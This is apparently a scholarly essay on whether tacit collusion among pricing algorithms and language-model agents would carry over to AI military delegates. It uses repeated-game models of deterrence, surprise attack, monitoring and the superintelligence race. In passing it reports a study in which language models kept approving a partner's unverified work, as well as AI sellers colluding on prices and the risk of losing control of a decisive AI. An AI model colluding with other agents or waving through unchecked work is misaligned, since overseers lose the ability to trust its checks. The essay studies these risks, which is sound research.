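Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, had raised a similar objection using a simpler market with just two prices. In that market, a program that remembers one period faces four situations and has 16 possible strategies, so one can examine every pair of strategies. They found that some pairs reproduce the familiar price cut and recovery without being collusive equilibria, and that a substantial share of the high prices did not come from collusive equilibria. The 2026 journal version grants that Q-learning can reach collusive equilibria, but only on timescales irrelevant to the firm's objective.

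### New partners

A program that has learned to deter price cuts should still deter them when paired with a program it didn't train with. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso randomly matched programs from separate training runs 2,000 times, again with learning off. The price index fell from 0.669 to 0.134, equivalent to a drop in the average price from about 1.78 to about 1.53. Prices were below the competitive level in 7.4 percent of the new pairs.

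The index was just as low, at 0.138, when the newly matched programs came from pairs that had settled on the same price, so differences in their usual prices alone do not explain the low value. Each program had learned reactions that brought its original pair back to the usual price, but these were fitted to the original partner's particular behavior and did not carry over to a new partner that behaved differently.

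The original experiment also included a rematch, but with learning left on. The profit gain fell from 85 percent to about 20 percent, then climbed back almost to its old level. The new pairs settled in less than a tenth of the time the first round of learning took. This recovery is the best reply to the rematching result, since it suggests that programs in a real market could restore high prices after a change of competitor. But the recovery still took tens of thousands of periods, and sellers earn less while they adjust. At one price change an hour, 10,000 periods last more than a year.

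Language models may differ from Q-learning programs here. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) found that models which had learned to approve a partner's unverified work often kept doing so with a new partner, although this was a joint checking task, not a market.

### High prices without any threat

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso point to fading experimentation as the source of the joint habit. Once each program almost always chooses what already looks best, the pair keeps visiting the same few situations, and the rest of each program's table of estimates stays close to its starting values or reflects a handful of trials. The estimates are then accurate for the prices the programs actually charge and unreliable for most others. Neither program corrects the errors, because it would have to leave the usual prices to discover them. In a related analysis, *Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo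 and Lerman, 2025) derives conditions on the learned estimates under which a pair can no longer leave high prices once experimentation ends.

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, describe how the errors can favour restraint. They study programs that play a prisoner's dilemma and cannot punish because they have no memory. Each program keeps one estimate for restraint and one for defection, and updates only the estimate for the move it just made.

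This example uses the payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 and ignores future rounds. Suppose both programs are holding back and one tries defection. It earns 5, so it defects again. The other now earns nothing from restraint, so its estimate of restraint's value falls and it soon defects too. Both then earn 1, their estimates of defection's value fall, and eventually both return to restraint and earn 3. Because they tend to switch at about the same time, each program mostly earns 3 from restraint and 1 from defection, and seldom earns the 5 that comes from defecting against a restrained partner. Banchio and Mantegazza call this link between the programs' errors spontaneous coupling, and they stress that monitoring plays only a limited role in it.

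An experiment by Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026), *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, gives this account some support. They registered their main hypothesis in advance and randomly assigned learning programs either to keep one partner throughout training or to change partners regularly. Keeping the same partner raised profits by 27% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly levels, and the effect was positive in all twenty paired runs.

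In half of the conditions, Arslan and colleagues hid the rival's prices from the part of the program that sets the price, so it could not see or punish an undercut. Keeping the same partner raised prices in these conditions by about as much as in the experiment overall. The effect on profits also lasted to the end of training where prices were hidden, but had faded by then where they were visible. Arslan and colleagues had not preregistered this comparison, so it deserves less weight than the main result. They also tested specific predictions of the coupling theory, and only about half of the results went in the predicted direction. The experiment is therefore good evidence that high prices can arise without punishment, but weaker evidence that coupling is the reason.

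### The case for genuine punishment

Calvano and colleagues accept that spurious collusion exists but argue that it depends on how the programs explore. In their 2023 experiments, two sellers offered identical goods at a cost of 1, and customers would pay up to 2. Some programs began by greatly overestimating what each price would earn, so each price they tried fell short of the estimate and they moved on to another. Programs without memory that explored this way got stuck at prices well above cost. Programs that explored at random almost always ended at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost.

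Programs that explored at random and remembered one period competed when they were impatient, as in the 2020 experiment, and raised prices only as they became more patient. Deterrence would produce this pattern, because later punishment can only influence a program that gives weight to later profits. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested only programs with a discount factor of 0.95, so their audit does not address this evidence. The two bodies of work are compatible if the partner's reactions influence what a program learns but its finished table protects the high price only against the undercuts that the pair happened to try.

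Too little exploration may also explain why Arslan and colleagues found high prices where punishment was impossible. Their programs trained for only 8,000 rounds and stopped experimenting much sooner. Real firms could hardly afford to try hundreds of thousands of random prices, so their programs may resemble the ones that explored too little.

Frick used a more modern method, in which one neural network sets the price and another estimates its value. Each observation improves the estimates for many similar prices, and learning takes about 50,000 periods instead of roughly a million. Frick distinguished programs that answer an undercut with low prices from programs that charge high prices whatever the rival does. A one-period undercut was unprofitable in 36 percent of tests. In the rest, the gain was usually very small, on the order of hundredths of a percent. About a fifth of the simulations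 with profitable undercuts contained punishment, but it was too mild to deter undercutting.

These results support the view that programs can learn to punish, but they also show that profits are a poor guide to whether programs have done so. Frick's programs captured on average about 30 percent of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit. Programs using a different learning method captured over 80 percent within about 5,000 periods, but they charged high prices whatever their rivals did, so any rival could have gained by undercutting them.

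Of the one-period undercuts that punishment deterred, 83 percent remained unprofitable when Frick repeated them for five periods. But Frick did not calculate the best plan against each partner. In the audit by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 92 percent of pairs passed the one-period test, yet almost every program could have gained from a better plan. The 36 percent may therefore overstate how often punishment deters a rival that plans. Frick leaves rematching to future work.

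Part of the disagreement is about what counts as punishment. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, count any response that is stronger than ordinary competition would produce and that makes the undercut unprofitable, whatever rule produces it. A seller that cares only about current profit also lowers its price when a rival does. In the Calvano market, it lowers its price by 29 to 44 percent of the rival's cut. Q-learning programs lowered theirs by 130 percent of the cut and the undercutter lost money, so by this definition they do punish. In the experiment by Arslan and colleagues where the rival could see the cut, ordinary competition accounted for a third to a half of the apparent punishment. Their test of whether the rest was learned punishment was inconclusive.

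Tran and Yu also put Q-learning programs into a simulated financial market, where a cartel would hold back its trades to avoid moving the price. The programs closed 86 percent of the gap between competitive and cartel behaviour. Yet when one of them traded more aggressively, the others did not react, and the deviation was profitable. The same learning method had produced retaliation in the pricing game, so its absence here weakens the case for expecting retaliation to carry over from markets to military rivalry.

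Tran and Yu found more variety when they trained small language models to set prices. A model trained against copies of itself learned a fixed markup and ignored its rival. A model trained against a rival that copied its last price learned to keep prices high but never to punish price cuts. A model trained against a rival that undercut it learned to match the cuts. When paired with copies of themselves, the last two models earned the same near-monopoly profits, but only the one that matched cuts could make undercutting unprofitable, and it did so in four of nine training runs when the cut was 10 percent. None of the models learned to fight the price war that would have deterred the undercutter, because they rarely tried one. When Tran and Yu forced price wars into the training, the models mostly learned to fight them only in similar situations.

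### From pricing programs to military delegates

The second premise of the transfer argument was that punishment keeps the programs' prices high. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that in the Calvano market a simple undercut against a familiar partner is usually unprofitable. A planned deviation can still be profitable against the same programs, and most of their pricing restraint disappears when they face an unfamiliar partner.

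A joint habit of that kind could hardly form between hostile states. The pricing programs acquired it through repeated trials against their actual partner, in which mistakes did little harm. In the original experiment, a program tried each price in each situation about 20 times through random experimentation alone. Two armies cannot try out surprise attacks on each other in this way. A state could train its delegate against a simulated enemy, but the delegate, like the rematched programs, would then have reactions fitted to a partner it will never meet again. The rematched programs recovered relatively quickly, but even that took tens of thousands of further rounds with the new partner.

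A habit would also be a poor defence against an enemy that plans. The researchers needed a pricing program's complete table to calculate the best plan against it, and a state would rarely know its rival's system that well. But general staffs and intelligence services exist partly to look for such weaknesses, and the stolen code of a military system could serve the same purpose as the table. A state that found a weakness could gain far more than a one-sixth increase in profit.

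Responses that do not distinguish a friendly departure from a hostile one pose a further danger. A seller that raises its price and sets off a price war loses some profit. If a government withdrew troops as a conciliatory gesture and its rival's delegate responded as if to an attack, the result could be a war that neither side wanted.

None of this refutes the theory of deterrence. A delegate that can plan is closer to the player in that theory than a Q-learning program is, because it can compare the gain from defecting with the losses that would follow, even without a long history with its rival. It may well hold back for that reason. But we would have to base that expectation on the theory itself, and on the behaviour of states and of AI systems that reason about consequences, because the pricing programs mostly came to keep their prices high in another way. The threat would also have to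 be stronger than the one the programs faced. It would have to make the rival's best plan unprofitable, not just its most obvious one, and in war the best plan may begin by destroying the forces that would retaliate.

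## Whether a state can still retaliate after it has been betrayed

A seller who finds in the morning that a competitor has undercut it can lower its own price by lunchtime. The condition for restraint in a repeated game relies on this ability to retaliate. A state may lose that ability if the defection is a surprise attack that destroys its bombers on the ground, in which case the attacker escapes the punishment that was supposed to deter it.

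Charles Lipson (1984), in *International Cooperation in Economic and Security Affairs*, asked why states cooperate so much more over trade than over arms, although no world government enforces either kind of bargain. He argued that in security matters, a state suffers an immediate and possibly grave loss if it holds back while its rival does not, and it also has more trouble monitoring its rival. Jervis had described the best situation for cooperation as one in which a state loses little if the other side cheats but loses a lot in the long run if cooperation breaks down. Lipson thought economic issues fit this description more often than military ones.

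Even Axelrod and Keohane, who favored the repeated-game approach, accepted that a state, unlike a firm in ordinary commerce, may be able to eliminate its rival, or at least the rival's power to retaliate. A decisive move is a defection that may do this.

### The condition for restraint with a decisive move

Suppose that a defection disables the victim for good with probability q. The attacker then earns W in every later period, where W is the value of having no rival left to fear. With probability 1 − q the attempt fails, the victim punishes as before, and both sides earn P from then on. On average, the attacker can expect

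V = qW + (1 − q)P

in each later period. V takes the place of P in the original condition, so restraint is at least as good as defection when

R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δV.

If V is smaller than T, this gives δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − V). The table uses the textbook values T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1. It also sets W = 5, so that a victor keeps earning what a defector earns in the first period.

| Chance that the defection is decisive (q) | Expected later payoff (V) | Discount factor that restraint requires |
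|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 1.4 | 0.56 |
| 0.25 | 2.0 | 0.67 |
| 0.40 | 2.6 | 0.83 |
| 0.50 | 3.0 | 1.00, which no player has |
| 0.60 | 3.4 | None is high enough |

In the original condition, patience favoured restraint because a state that defected faced only punishment in later periods. Here it may also gain a prize in those periods. Once V exceeds R, the later periods taken together favour defection, and no amount of patience sustains restraint.

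The tipping point is the value of q at which V equals R, which is (R − P)/(W − P). It depends heavily on what victory and failure are worth. If lasting supremacy brings 11 a period instead of 5, the tipping point falls from one half to one fifth. If a conqueror has to garrison a hostile country and ends up with less than it had in peacetime, there is no tipping point. A worse punishment for failure raises the tipping point. If a failed attack leads to nuclear retaliation, so that P is −19 instead of 1, restraint becomes impossible only when the attacker's chance of success is above 92 percent.

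This model is illustrative, and its numbers do not describe any actual rivalry. It leaves out allies, partial victories and the possibility that a beaten state recovers. It also treats q as known, whereas governments act on their own estimates of q, which may be badly wrong. The model still shows a gap in the argument that collusion among pricing algorithms carries over to states, because q was zero in the Calvano market and the programs there could not have learned anything about decisive moves.

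### When a longer future makes war more attractive

A high enough q makes patience useless in the table, and it can also make patience dangerous. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, argued that wars need not result from error or irrationality. Two adversaries may both do better today by settling. But if gaining on an opponent today makes it easier to gain again tomorrow, the rewards of victory compound, and settling means giving up the chance of a permanent advantage.

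The same formula can produce this effect. Suppose an attack yields nothing at first, so T is 0, but has a 75 percent chance of removing the rival. With W = 5 and P = 1, V is 4. A government with a discount factor of 0.6 gets an average of 3 a period from peace and 2.4 from attacking, so it keeps the peace. At 0.9, attacking yields 3.6, so the government goes to war. The threshold is again a discount factor, here 0.75, but now governments above it go to war.

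*Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2009) identifies two conditions behind this reversal. First, the adversaries cannot make binding long-term agreements about arms, although they can make short-term settlements backed by the threat of war. Second, a war changes their relative strength in later periods in a way that a settlement does not. Under these conditions, both sides keep paying during peacetime for the forces that protect their bargaining position. A side that eliminates its rival saves that expense for good. In 2007, countries spent an average of about 2.5 percent of national income on their armed forces, and very few spent less than 1 percent.

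McBride and Skaperdas also ran a laboratory experiment. Subjects chose between a guaranteed payoff from settling and the uncertain outcome of a conflict, and after each round the game continued with a fixed probability. Subjects chose conflict more often when the game was likely to continue, especially compared with a one-round game. In the version published in 2014, they again report that the data confirmed the prediction. Because the subjects risked only small sums, the experiment shows that people respond to this incentive, but not how often it starts wars.

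The historical cases are suggestive at best. McBride and Skaperdas ask why the First World War continued after the trenches had made the stalemate and its toll obvious to almost everyone, and why the United States did not accept the advantageous peace that Japan was seeking in 1945. They argue that the governments were thinking about their position after the war. But domestic politics, anger and the difficulty of admitting failure could explain much of this behaviour.

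They say that their result does not contradict the standard theory. Punishment cannot sustain peace if the loser can no longer punish, but where both sides would survive a war, a peaceful equilibrium may exist alongside the warlike one, and which one the players reach is an open question. But it can no longer be presumed that caring more about the future favours peace. The pricing programs had a discount factor of 0.95, and designers of AI delegates might naturally give a military system similar patience to make it more cooperative. If the system believed that it could win decisively, that patience could make it more willing to attack.

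### How a relative gain becomes an absolute loss

A state can also weaken itself by accepting a bargain that favours its rival. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, argued that a state that cares only about its own welfare may still refuse a profitable deal if the use of force is a real option and the deal would help the other side use it. Scholars of international politics had argued for years about whether states care most about their own gains or about doing better than others, and they usually treated this as a question of what states want. Powell instead traced the difference to the constraints that states face.

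In an invented example, states A and B can trade in the first period, which gives A 3 units of resources and B 6, or refuse, which gives each of them 2. Each also holds half of a territory worth 12. In the second period, either state can attack to take the whole territory, and its chance of winning equals its share of the resources from the first period.

Suppose war reduces each side's payoff by 1. If they don't trade, they are equally strong, so an attacker can expect 6 − 1 = 5 and both prefer to keep their 6. If they trade, B has two thirds of the resources and attacks, because it can expect 8 − 1 = 7 from war, which is more than 6. A can then expect only 4 − 1 = 3. Over the two periods A gets 6 with the trade and 8 without it, so it turns down a deal that would have raised its income in the first period.

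Now suppose war takes 3 from each side's payoff. B can expect only 5 from attacking, so it leaves A alone. A gets 9 with the trade and 8 without it, so it accepts. Only the loss from war differs between the two cases, since A's preferences are the same in both.

*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a commentary that recommends Powell's work, argues that the usual contrast between absolute and relative gains is more confusing than helpful, because dividing a good always involves relative gains. When India accepts the status quo in its dispute with China, China keeps what it has and India gets less than it wants, even if goodwill follows. Powell's argument adds a reason to worry about such a division even when both sides gain from it.

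In the pricing experiments, the Gemini sellers could safely let the DeepSeek sellers take a larger share of the profit, because the DeepSeek sellers could not use it to harm them. A state that let its rival gain more in the same way might be helping to fund the rival's next attack.

### Prices reset, weapons accumulate

In the Calvano market, a seller that charged 1.54 yesterday can charge 1.93 today, and yesterday's price has no further effect except through what the programs have stored. Economists would call a month's profit a flow, whereas weapons are a stock. The weapons a state builds this year are still there next year unless they wear out or somebody dismantles them.

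A defector's head start can weaken retaliation even when the victim survives. A seller draws level with its rival as soon as it matches a price cut, but a state that matches its rival's rate of arms production can remain behind. Suppose two states have 100 missiles each and can build 20 a year. If one builds for two years before the other responds, and then both build at full speed, the victim stays 40 missiles behind. It can close the gap only by building faster than the defector, although 40 missiles would hardly matter once both arsenals were large enough.

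Because arms accumulate, very low levels of them are also fragile. A secret addition of 20 missiles gives a state a three-to-one lead if both sides started with 10, but only an eleven-to-ten lead if both started with 200. James Fearon's 2018 article on the costs of anarchy models this problem by letting states choose both how much to arm and whether to attack. Even under mutual restraint, a state must keep enough arms to deter a breakout, in which its rival suddenly builds up and attacks before the state can catch up. So states may be able to agree on fewer weapons than an arms race would produce, but they cannot safely disarm completely.

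If tacit collusion does carry over to states, its success would therefore look different. Two states that restrain each other as well as they can may still be spending heavily on forces they hope never to use, whereas sellers who fully restrain each other charge the monopoly price and have no further expenses.

### Striking first out of fear

In the cases so far, the attacker wanted something from the attack. Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) describes a situation in which neither side wants anything from an attack, and calls it the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Each side prefers peace to attacking, but striking first is much better than being struck first. Each therefore has to consider that the other may attack out of fear, and that the other has the same worry.

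Let peace be worth 3 to each side, striking first 2, a simultaneous exchange −5, and being struck first −20. This is a Stag Hunt, since nobody gains by attacking a peaceful rival. If a government thinks its rival will attack with probability p, it does better to strike when

2(1 − p) − 5p > 3(1 − p) − 20p,

which simplifies to p > 1/16. A suspicion of a little over 6 percent is enough to start a war that both sides would have preferred to avoid. And a government that knows its rival is doing the same calculation has grounds for raising its own estimate of p.

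Jervis compares this to a police officer in a dark alley facing a suspect who seems to be holding a weapon. He also quotes Bismarck, who once likened preventive war to suicide from fear of death, but who also said that no government that thought war inevitable would be foolish enough to let the enemy choose the moment. In a footnote written during the tensions of the early 1980s, Lipson observed that as both superpowers' fear of a pre-emptive strike grew, cooperation on strategic weapons became harder just when they needed it most.

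A state that is betrayed may lose the ability to retaliate, whereas a seller in a price war can wait and still respond. Jervis argues that a player who can survive being exploited does not have to choose at the same moment as its rival, and can wait to see what the rival does. He contrasts Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain, an island with stable politics, could let an aggressor show its intentions before acting. Austria had strong neighbours on every side and would already be in grave danger by then, so it claimed a right to intervene early in other states, which alarmed them.

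### Weapons that survive an attack

All of these difficulties shrink if the victim can still retaliate. A state has a secure second strike if its forces can retaliate even after a full attack. In the model above, such forces lower q, and if they are nuclear, they make P disastrous for the attacker. They also remove the reason to strike first out of fear. If war is ruinous for a state whether it attacks first or is attacked, with a payoff of, say, −20 either way, then waiting is never worse than attacking, however suspicious its government is.

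Whether a state's missiles survive a first strike depends partly on how many warheads each missile carries. Suppose each side has 100 land-based missiles, and it takes two warheads to be sure of destroying one missile in its silo. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker that fires all 100 destroys 50 and has nothing left against the other 50. If each missile carries ten warheads, the attacker can destroy all 100 with 20 missiles and still have 80. Whoever fires first then wins, although the number of missiles is the same. This is why many of the analysts Jervis cites wanted to limit missiles with several independently aimed warheads.

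States usually protect their ability to retaliate by putting missiles on submarines. To destroy a submarine, an enemy must first find it, which takes anti-submarine forces rather than more missiles. Each side can therefore build as many submarine missiles as it likes without threatening the other's, and Jervis concludes that this cuts the link that drives the arms race. He admits that a state may still want to study anti-submarine warfare to learn whether its own submarines are safe, and that it may need anti-submarine forces to protect its shipping in a long conventional war. Jervis also thought in 1978 that submarine missiles were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets. They have since become much more accurate, so that part of his argument no longer holds, but the argument depended more on the difficulty of finding submarines.

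Limited war raises another objection. A state with more missiles might destroy the other side's forces a few at a time, while the victim avoids striking cities for fear of losing its own. Jervis replies that no state can safely start such a war unless the other side accepts its limits. A government that consistently calls limited nuclear war mad gains some protection, since its rival cannot count on a limited response. An AI delegate would have to make its refusal to fight a limited war believable, and an enemy that had stolen its code might be able to tell if it was bluffing.

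The bombers and missiles of the 1950s were vulnerable, so by Jervis's own logic the temptation to strike first should have been very strong. He suggests that the period would have been more dangerous if decision makers had understood their position. In the pricing experiments, almost every program left its partner open to some profitable plan that neither had discovered. An AI delegate good enough to find such plans in war would remove the protection of not noticing them, and would do so most quickly where forces were most vulnerable.

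### Offence, defence and telling them apart

Jervis generalises the point about submarines by asking whether it is easier to take territory and destroy forces than to protect them, and whether the weapons and postures used for attack differ from those used for defence. The possible answers give four situations.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | The most dangerous case. Peaceful states buy what aggressors buy and gain by striking first. Nuclear example: vulnerable missiles aimed at each other. | A milder security dilemma. States can find compatible policies if their demands are reasonable. Nuclear example: well-protected land-based missiles with one warhead each. |
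| **Offensive and defensive forces look different** | States can arm without threatening others, but aggression may succeed. A rival's purchases give warning. Nuclear example: missile submarines that an enemy can hunt down. | The safest case. Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive weapons. Nuclear example: missile submarines that nobody can find. |

When defence has the advantage, each state can answer its rival's arms spending with a smaller amount, so the race eventually stops. Suppose that one dollar of defence offsets two dollars of offence. If one state spends an extra $10 billion, its rival restores its own security with $5 billion, the first state answers with $2.5 billion, and so on. In total, the first state adds about $13 billion and its rival about $7 billion. If instead each dollar requires an answer of $1.20, every round is larger than the last.

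Jervis places most of history in the top right cell, because fortifications made attack difficult but armies and mobile guns could be used for attack or defence. Before 1914, European leaders thought that attack had a great advantage and saw little difference between offensive and defensive preparations. They therefore behaved as if they were in the top left, and once war seemed likely, each rushed to mobilise before the others. Jervis argues that their technology would have put them in the bottom right if they had understood it. In the model's terms, the true q was low, but the general staffs believed it was high and acted on that belief.

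An AI delegate with a better estimate of q than the generals of 1914 might have held back, while one trained on simulations that exaggerate the success of surprise attacks would repeat their mistake. Most military software seems likely to fall in the top row, because a system that finds the gaps in a country's own air defences can also find them in an enemy's. An outsider who knew only that the system existed could not tell which purpose it was for.

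### Dividing the stake

States can also reduce the danger of a single ruinous betrayal by breaking a large transaction into small ones, an idea Jervis takes from Schelling. Suppose two states want to scrap part of their arsenals, and continued cooperation is worth 2 more per period to each than open hostility. If they scrap the weapons all at once, a cheater gains 20, and the required discount factor is 20/22, or about 0.91. If they do it in ten equal steps and each checks the other after every step, a cheater gains 2, and the required discount factor is 2/4, or 0.5. The victim also loses only a tenth as much before it finds out. Jervis thinks wars between satisfied states would be much more common if international politics did not usually consist of such small transactions.

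This brings states closer to the pricing programs, which competed over thousands of tiny stakes. But it works only for things that can be divided. States can remove troops from a border one division at a time or open airfields for inspection one by one. They cannot divide a surprise attack, because the attacker decides how large the stake is. Later steps may also carry larger stakes than earlier ones. Going from 200 missiles to 190 hardly changes the chances of a breakout, whereas going from 20 to 10 may change them a great deal, so q could rise past the tipping point during the last steps of disarmament.

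### Advanced AI as the decisive advantage

Some people expect AI itself to provide the decisive move. Advocates of racing to build artificial superintelligence, an AI system that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all mental tasks, argue that the first state to have it could overpower any other. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, to reach human-level general AI first. If the advocates are right about superintelligence, q is close to 1 for whoever wins the race, and restraint looks hopeless.

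In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the premise for the sake of argument and reason that a decisive advantage would require a sudden jump in military capability, because rivals could keep up with a gradual improvement or interfere in time. The system would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, since a state that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons is not at anyone's mercy.

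A rival that foresaw this would have reason to act before the system was finished, perhaps by attacking data centres and chip factories with conventional or cyber weapons. A decisive move that takes years to prepare thus gives the victim a chance to punish in advance. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which states regularly attacked when they were falling behind. Secrecy would not help the leading state much, because spies who got in could steal the system and close the gap, and a rival whose spies were kept out would have more reason to use force.

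The sudden jump that makes the system decisive would also leave its makers little time to learn how to control it, and if they lost control, a system able to defeat the world's armies would threaten them too. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could overpower their own country's institutions. Katzke and Futerman conclude that winning the race may be worse for a state than nobody racing. In the notation used here, T is below R, so the game is a trust dilemma, also called Stag Hunt.

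Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. (The printed table fits their description only if the column player's payoff comes first.) With these numbers, a state should hold back unless it is at least 89 percent sure that its rival will race. The threshold is so high mainly because holding back alone is only slightly worse than a mutual race. Yet the argument's premise is that the loser ends up at the winner's mercy. If that outcome is worth −100 instead of 0, and the other numbers stay the same, racing becomes the better choice once a state thinks there is a chance of just over 7 percent that its rival will race.

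Katzke and Futerman give an example that is closer to the second case. A government sees a 10 percent chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence it built, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it does not. If it regards the two disasters as equally bad, it builds. Two states could therefore both prefer mutual restraint and still race because each sees a 20 percent chance that the other will build. If the government put the risk of losing control at 30 percent, it would not build, so the decision depends heavily on how dangerous it thinks its own system would be. The argument also depends on the government preferring mutual restraint to victory. It fails for a government that is confident of controlling the system and wants supremacy for its own sake, because that government ranks victory above mutual restraint (T above R).

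Where the argument does hold, the threat of later punishment is irrelevant. Each state needs grounds for believing that the other is not building the system, so Katzke and Futerman hope for verification. With the payoff of −100, a state would have to be about 93 percent confident that its rival was holding back, and the rival's word could not reasonably make it that confident.

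## Whether rivals can see each other's moves

A state that needs to be 93 percent sure of its rival's restraint has to rely on what it can observe. Lipson's other reason why states cooperate less over arms than over trade was poor monitoring. A state may not know whether a rival has done anything, which rival did it, what it was for, or how much it matters.

| What the other side may not know | A rival cuts its posted price | A rival builds weapons | A rival breaks into a computer network |
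|---|---|---|---|
| Whether anything happened | Visible at once | May stay secret for years | May stay unnoticed for months |
| Who did it | Obvious | Usually clear once the weapons come to light | Often disputed |
| What it was for | To win customers, or to clear old stock | To attack, defend or bargain | To spy, or to prepare sabotage |
| How much it matters | A seller can estimate its lost sales | Depends on how the weapons would perform in a war | Depends on what the intruder can still do |

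A seller can learn nearly everything it needs to know about a rival's move from the posted price. It may not know why the rival cut its price, but matching the cut is usually sensible whatever the reason. States have to care more about motives, because a response that would deter an aggressor may convince a frightened neighbour that it was right to arm.

Cyber operations can leave all four questions unanswered. In 2020 intruders entered American government networks through an update from the software company SolarWinds, and nobody noticed for most of the year. The malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained planted clues that pointed to North Korea. More than two and a half years later, the US Justice Department charged officers of Russian military intelligence over the attack. Even a victim that finds an intruder quickly may not know the intruder's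 aim, since spying on a power grid and preparing to shut it down can begin with the same break-in. A victim that retaliates against the wrong state gives an innocent state a grievance and leaves the attacker unpunished.

### Price wars without a culprit

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studies a cartel whose members cannot see each other's moves. Each firm chooses its output and then sees only the market price, which also depends on unpredictable demand.

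Suppose two firms have no costs, and the price is 310 minus their total output in a good month and 290 minus their total output in a bad one. Good and bad months are equally likely. If each firm produces 75 units, the price is 160 in a good month and 140 in a bad one, and the firms share the monopoly profit, earning an average of 11,250 each a month. Under competition, each would produce 100 units and earn an average of 10,000. If one firm secretly raises its output to 95 while the other stays at 75, its average profit rises to 12,350, but the price in a good month falls to 140, so the other firm cannot tell from that price whether its rival cheated or the month was bad.

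In a bad month the price would fall to 120 and expose the cheating. In Green and Porter's model, demand varies so widely that no price proves that a firm cheated. The firms therefore need a cutoff price. They restrict output while the price stays above it, and when the price falls below it they produce at the competitive level for a while before restricting output again. In this equilibrium no firm ever cheats, and every firm knows this. They still have to fight price wars after bad months, because if they did not respond to low prices, a firm could cheat safely.

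These false alarms are expensive but bearable. If one occurs on average once every ten months of restraint, and each sets off a four-month price war, the firms spend 29 percent of their time in price wars and still keep about 71 percent of the extra profit from collusion.

With permanent punishment, the effect on the required discount factor is easy to calculate. Let g be the chance that a defection sets off punishment, and f the chance that punishment begins after a period in which nobody defected. Holding back is worth

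V = R + δ[(1 − f)V + fP/(1 − δ)],

and defecting once is worth

T + δ[(1 − g)V + gP/(1 − δ)].

With the textbook payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, restraint is at least as good when

δ ≥ 1/(1 + g − 2f).

| Chance of punishment after a defection (g) | Chance of punishment after restraint (f) | Discount factor that restraint requires |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 5% | 0.56 |
| 50% | 5% | 0.71 |
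| 30% | 5% | 0.83 |
| 30% | 15% | 1.00, which no player has |

With these payoffs, a false alarm does twice as much damage as a missed defection. It makes restraint less rewarding. It can also bring punishment on a player who holds back, so cheating adds less to the risk of punishment.

Uncertain attribution lowers g. If a victim notices half of all break-ins and correctly identifies the state behind 60 percent of those, an attacker faces punishment only 30 percent of the time. The victim could retaliate on weaker evidence, but that would raise f, and demanding stronger evidence would let more attackers go unpunished.

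### False alarms between armed states

Suppose a government sees its rival's mobile missile launchers leave their base, which may be for an exercise or to prepare an attack. Suppose also that the chance of the rival preparing an attack in any given week is one in a thousand. If the rival holds an exercise every 20 weeks on average, the chance that this departure means an attack is about 0.001/(0.001 + 0.05), or 2 percent. If it holds one every 100 weeks, the chance is about 0.001/(0.001 + 0.01), or 9 percent.

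In the earlier example of two states that feared a surprise attack, striking first became the better choice once a state put the chance of an attack at just over 6 percent. A government could therefore stay calm or go to war over the same movement of launchers, depending on how often the rival trains its crews. Announcing exercises in advance would help, though a state planning an attack could announce an exercise too.

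In Green and Porter's model, a cartel survives false alarms because its price wars end. If the firms punished forever, the first month bad enough to trigger a price war would end the cartel. A state that responds to a false alarm by destroying its rival's forces may be unable to undo that response. If there is a 1 percent chance each year that a false alarm sets off such a response, the chance of at least one in 50 years is about 40 percent.

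A government can answer ambiguous signals with reversible measures, such as sanctions or a higher state of alert. This is closest to what the firms do. It works less well against a decisive move, because the victim may lose its forces while it waits for better evidence. Very short reaction times make this worse.

The firms punish even though they know nobody cheated, because the rule would no longer deter cheating if they made exceptions. This reasoning is also disturbing when applied to war, because an AI delegate that strictly followed the same rule would retaliate against a state it believed innocent.

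### Learning programs in noisy markets

In *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues put two Q-learning programs into the market from the example above, with the same good and bad months. Each program chose among 15 levels of output and remembered only the last price. Over 1,000 sessions, the programs captured an average of 76 percent of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit. They captured 80 percent when demand was just as random but they knew each other's output. When the researchers increased the swings in demand to as much as a third of its average level, the programs captured 72 percent without that knowledge and 84 percent with it.

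These comparisons slightly understate the damage from poor monitoring, because programs that remembered only the price did better under steady demand than programs that remembered both outputs. Calvano and colleagues correct for this and put the loss at about 9 percentage points with small swings in demand and 17 with large ones.

The programs learned to end their price wars even though they had no record of when one had begun. They produced more when the last price was lower. The first round of punishment was the harshest, but the price then recovered a little, so the next round was milder, and over several periods the programs returned to restrained output. They responded this way to a fall in demand as well as to a rival's defection, as Green and Porter's firms do.

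When a rival increased its output, the programs increased theirs too, whereas a seller maximizing only current profit in this market would have produced less. This is better evidence of punishment than the price cuts in the original experiment, which ordinary competition could partly explain. But the researchers did not test the programs against new partners or against a rival that plans, the tests that the pricing programs had failed. Real surprise attacks are also too rare for a government to learn to interpret warning signs as the programs learned to interpret prices.

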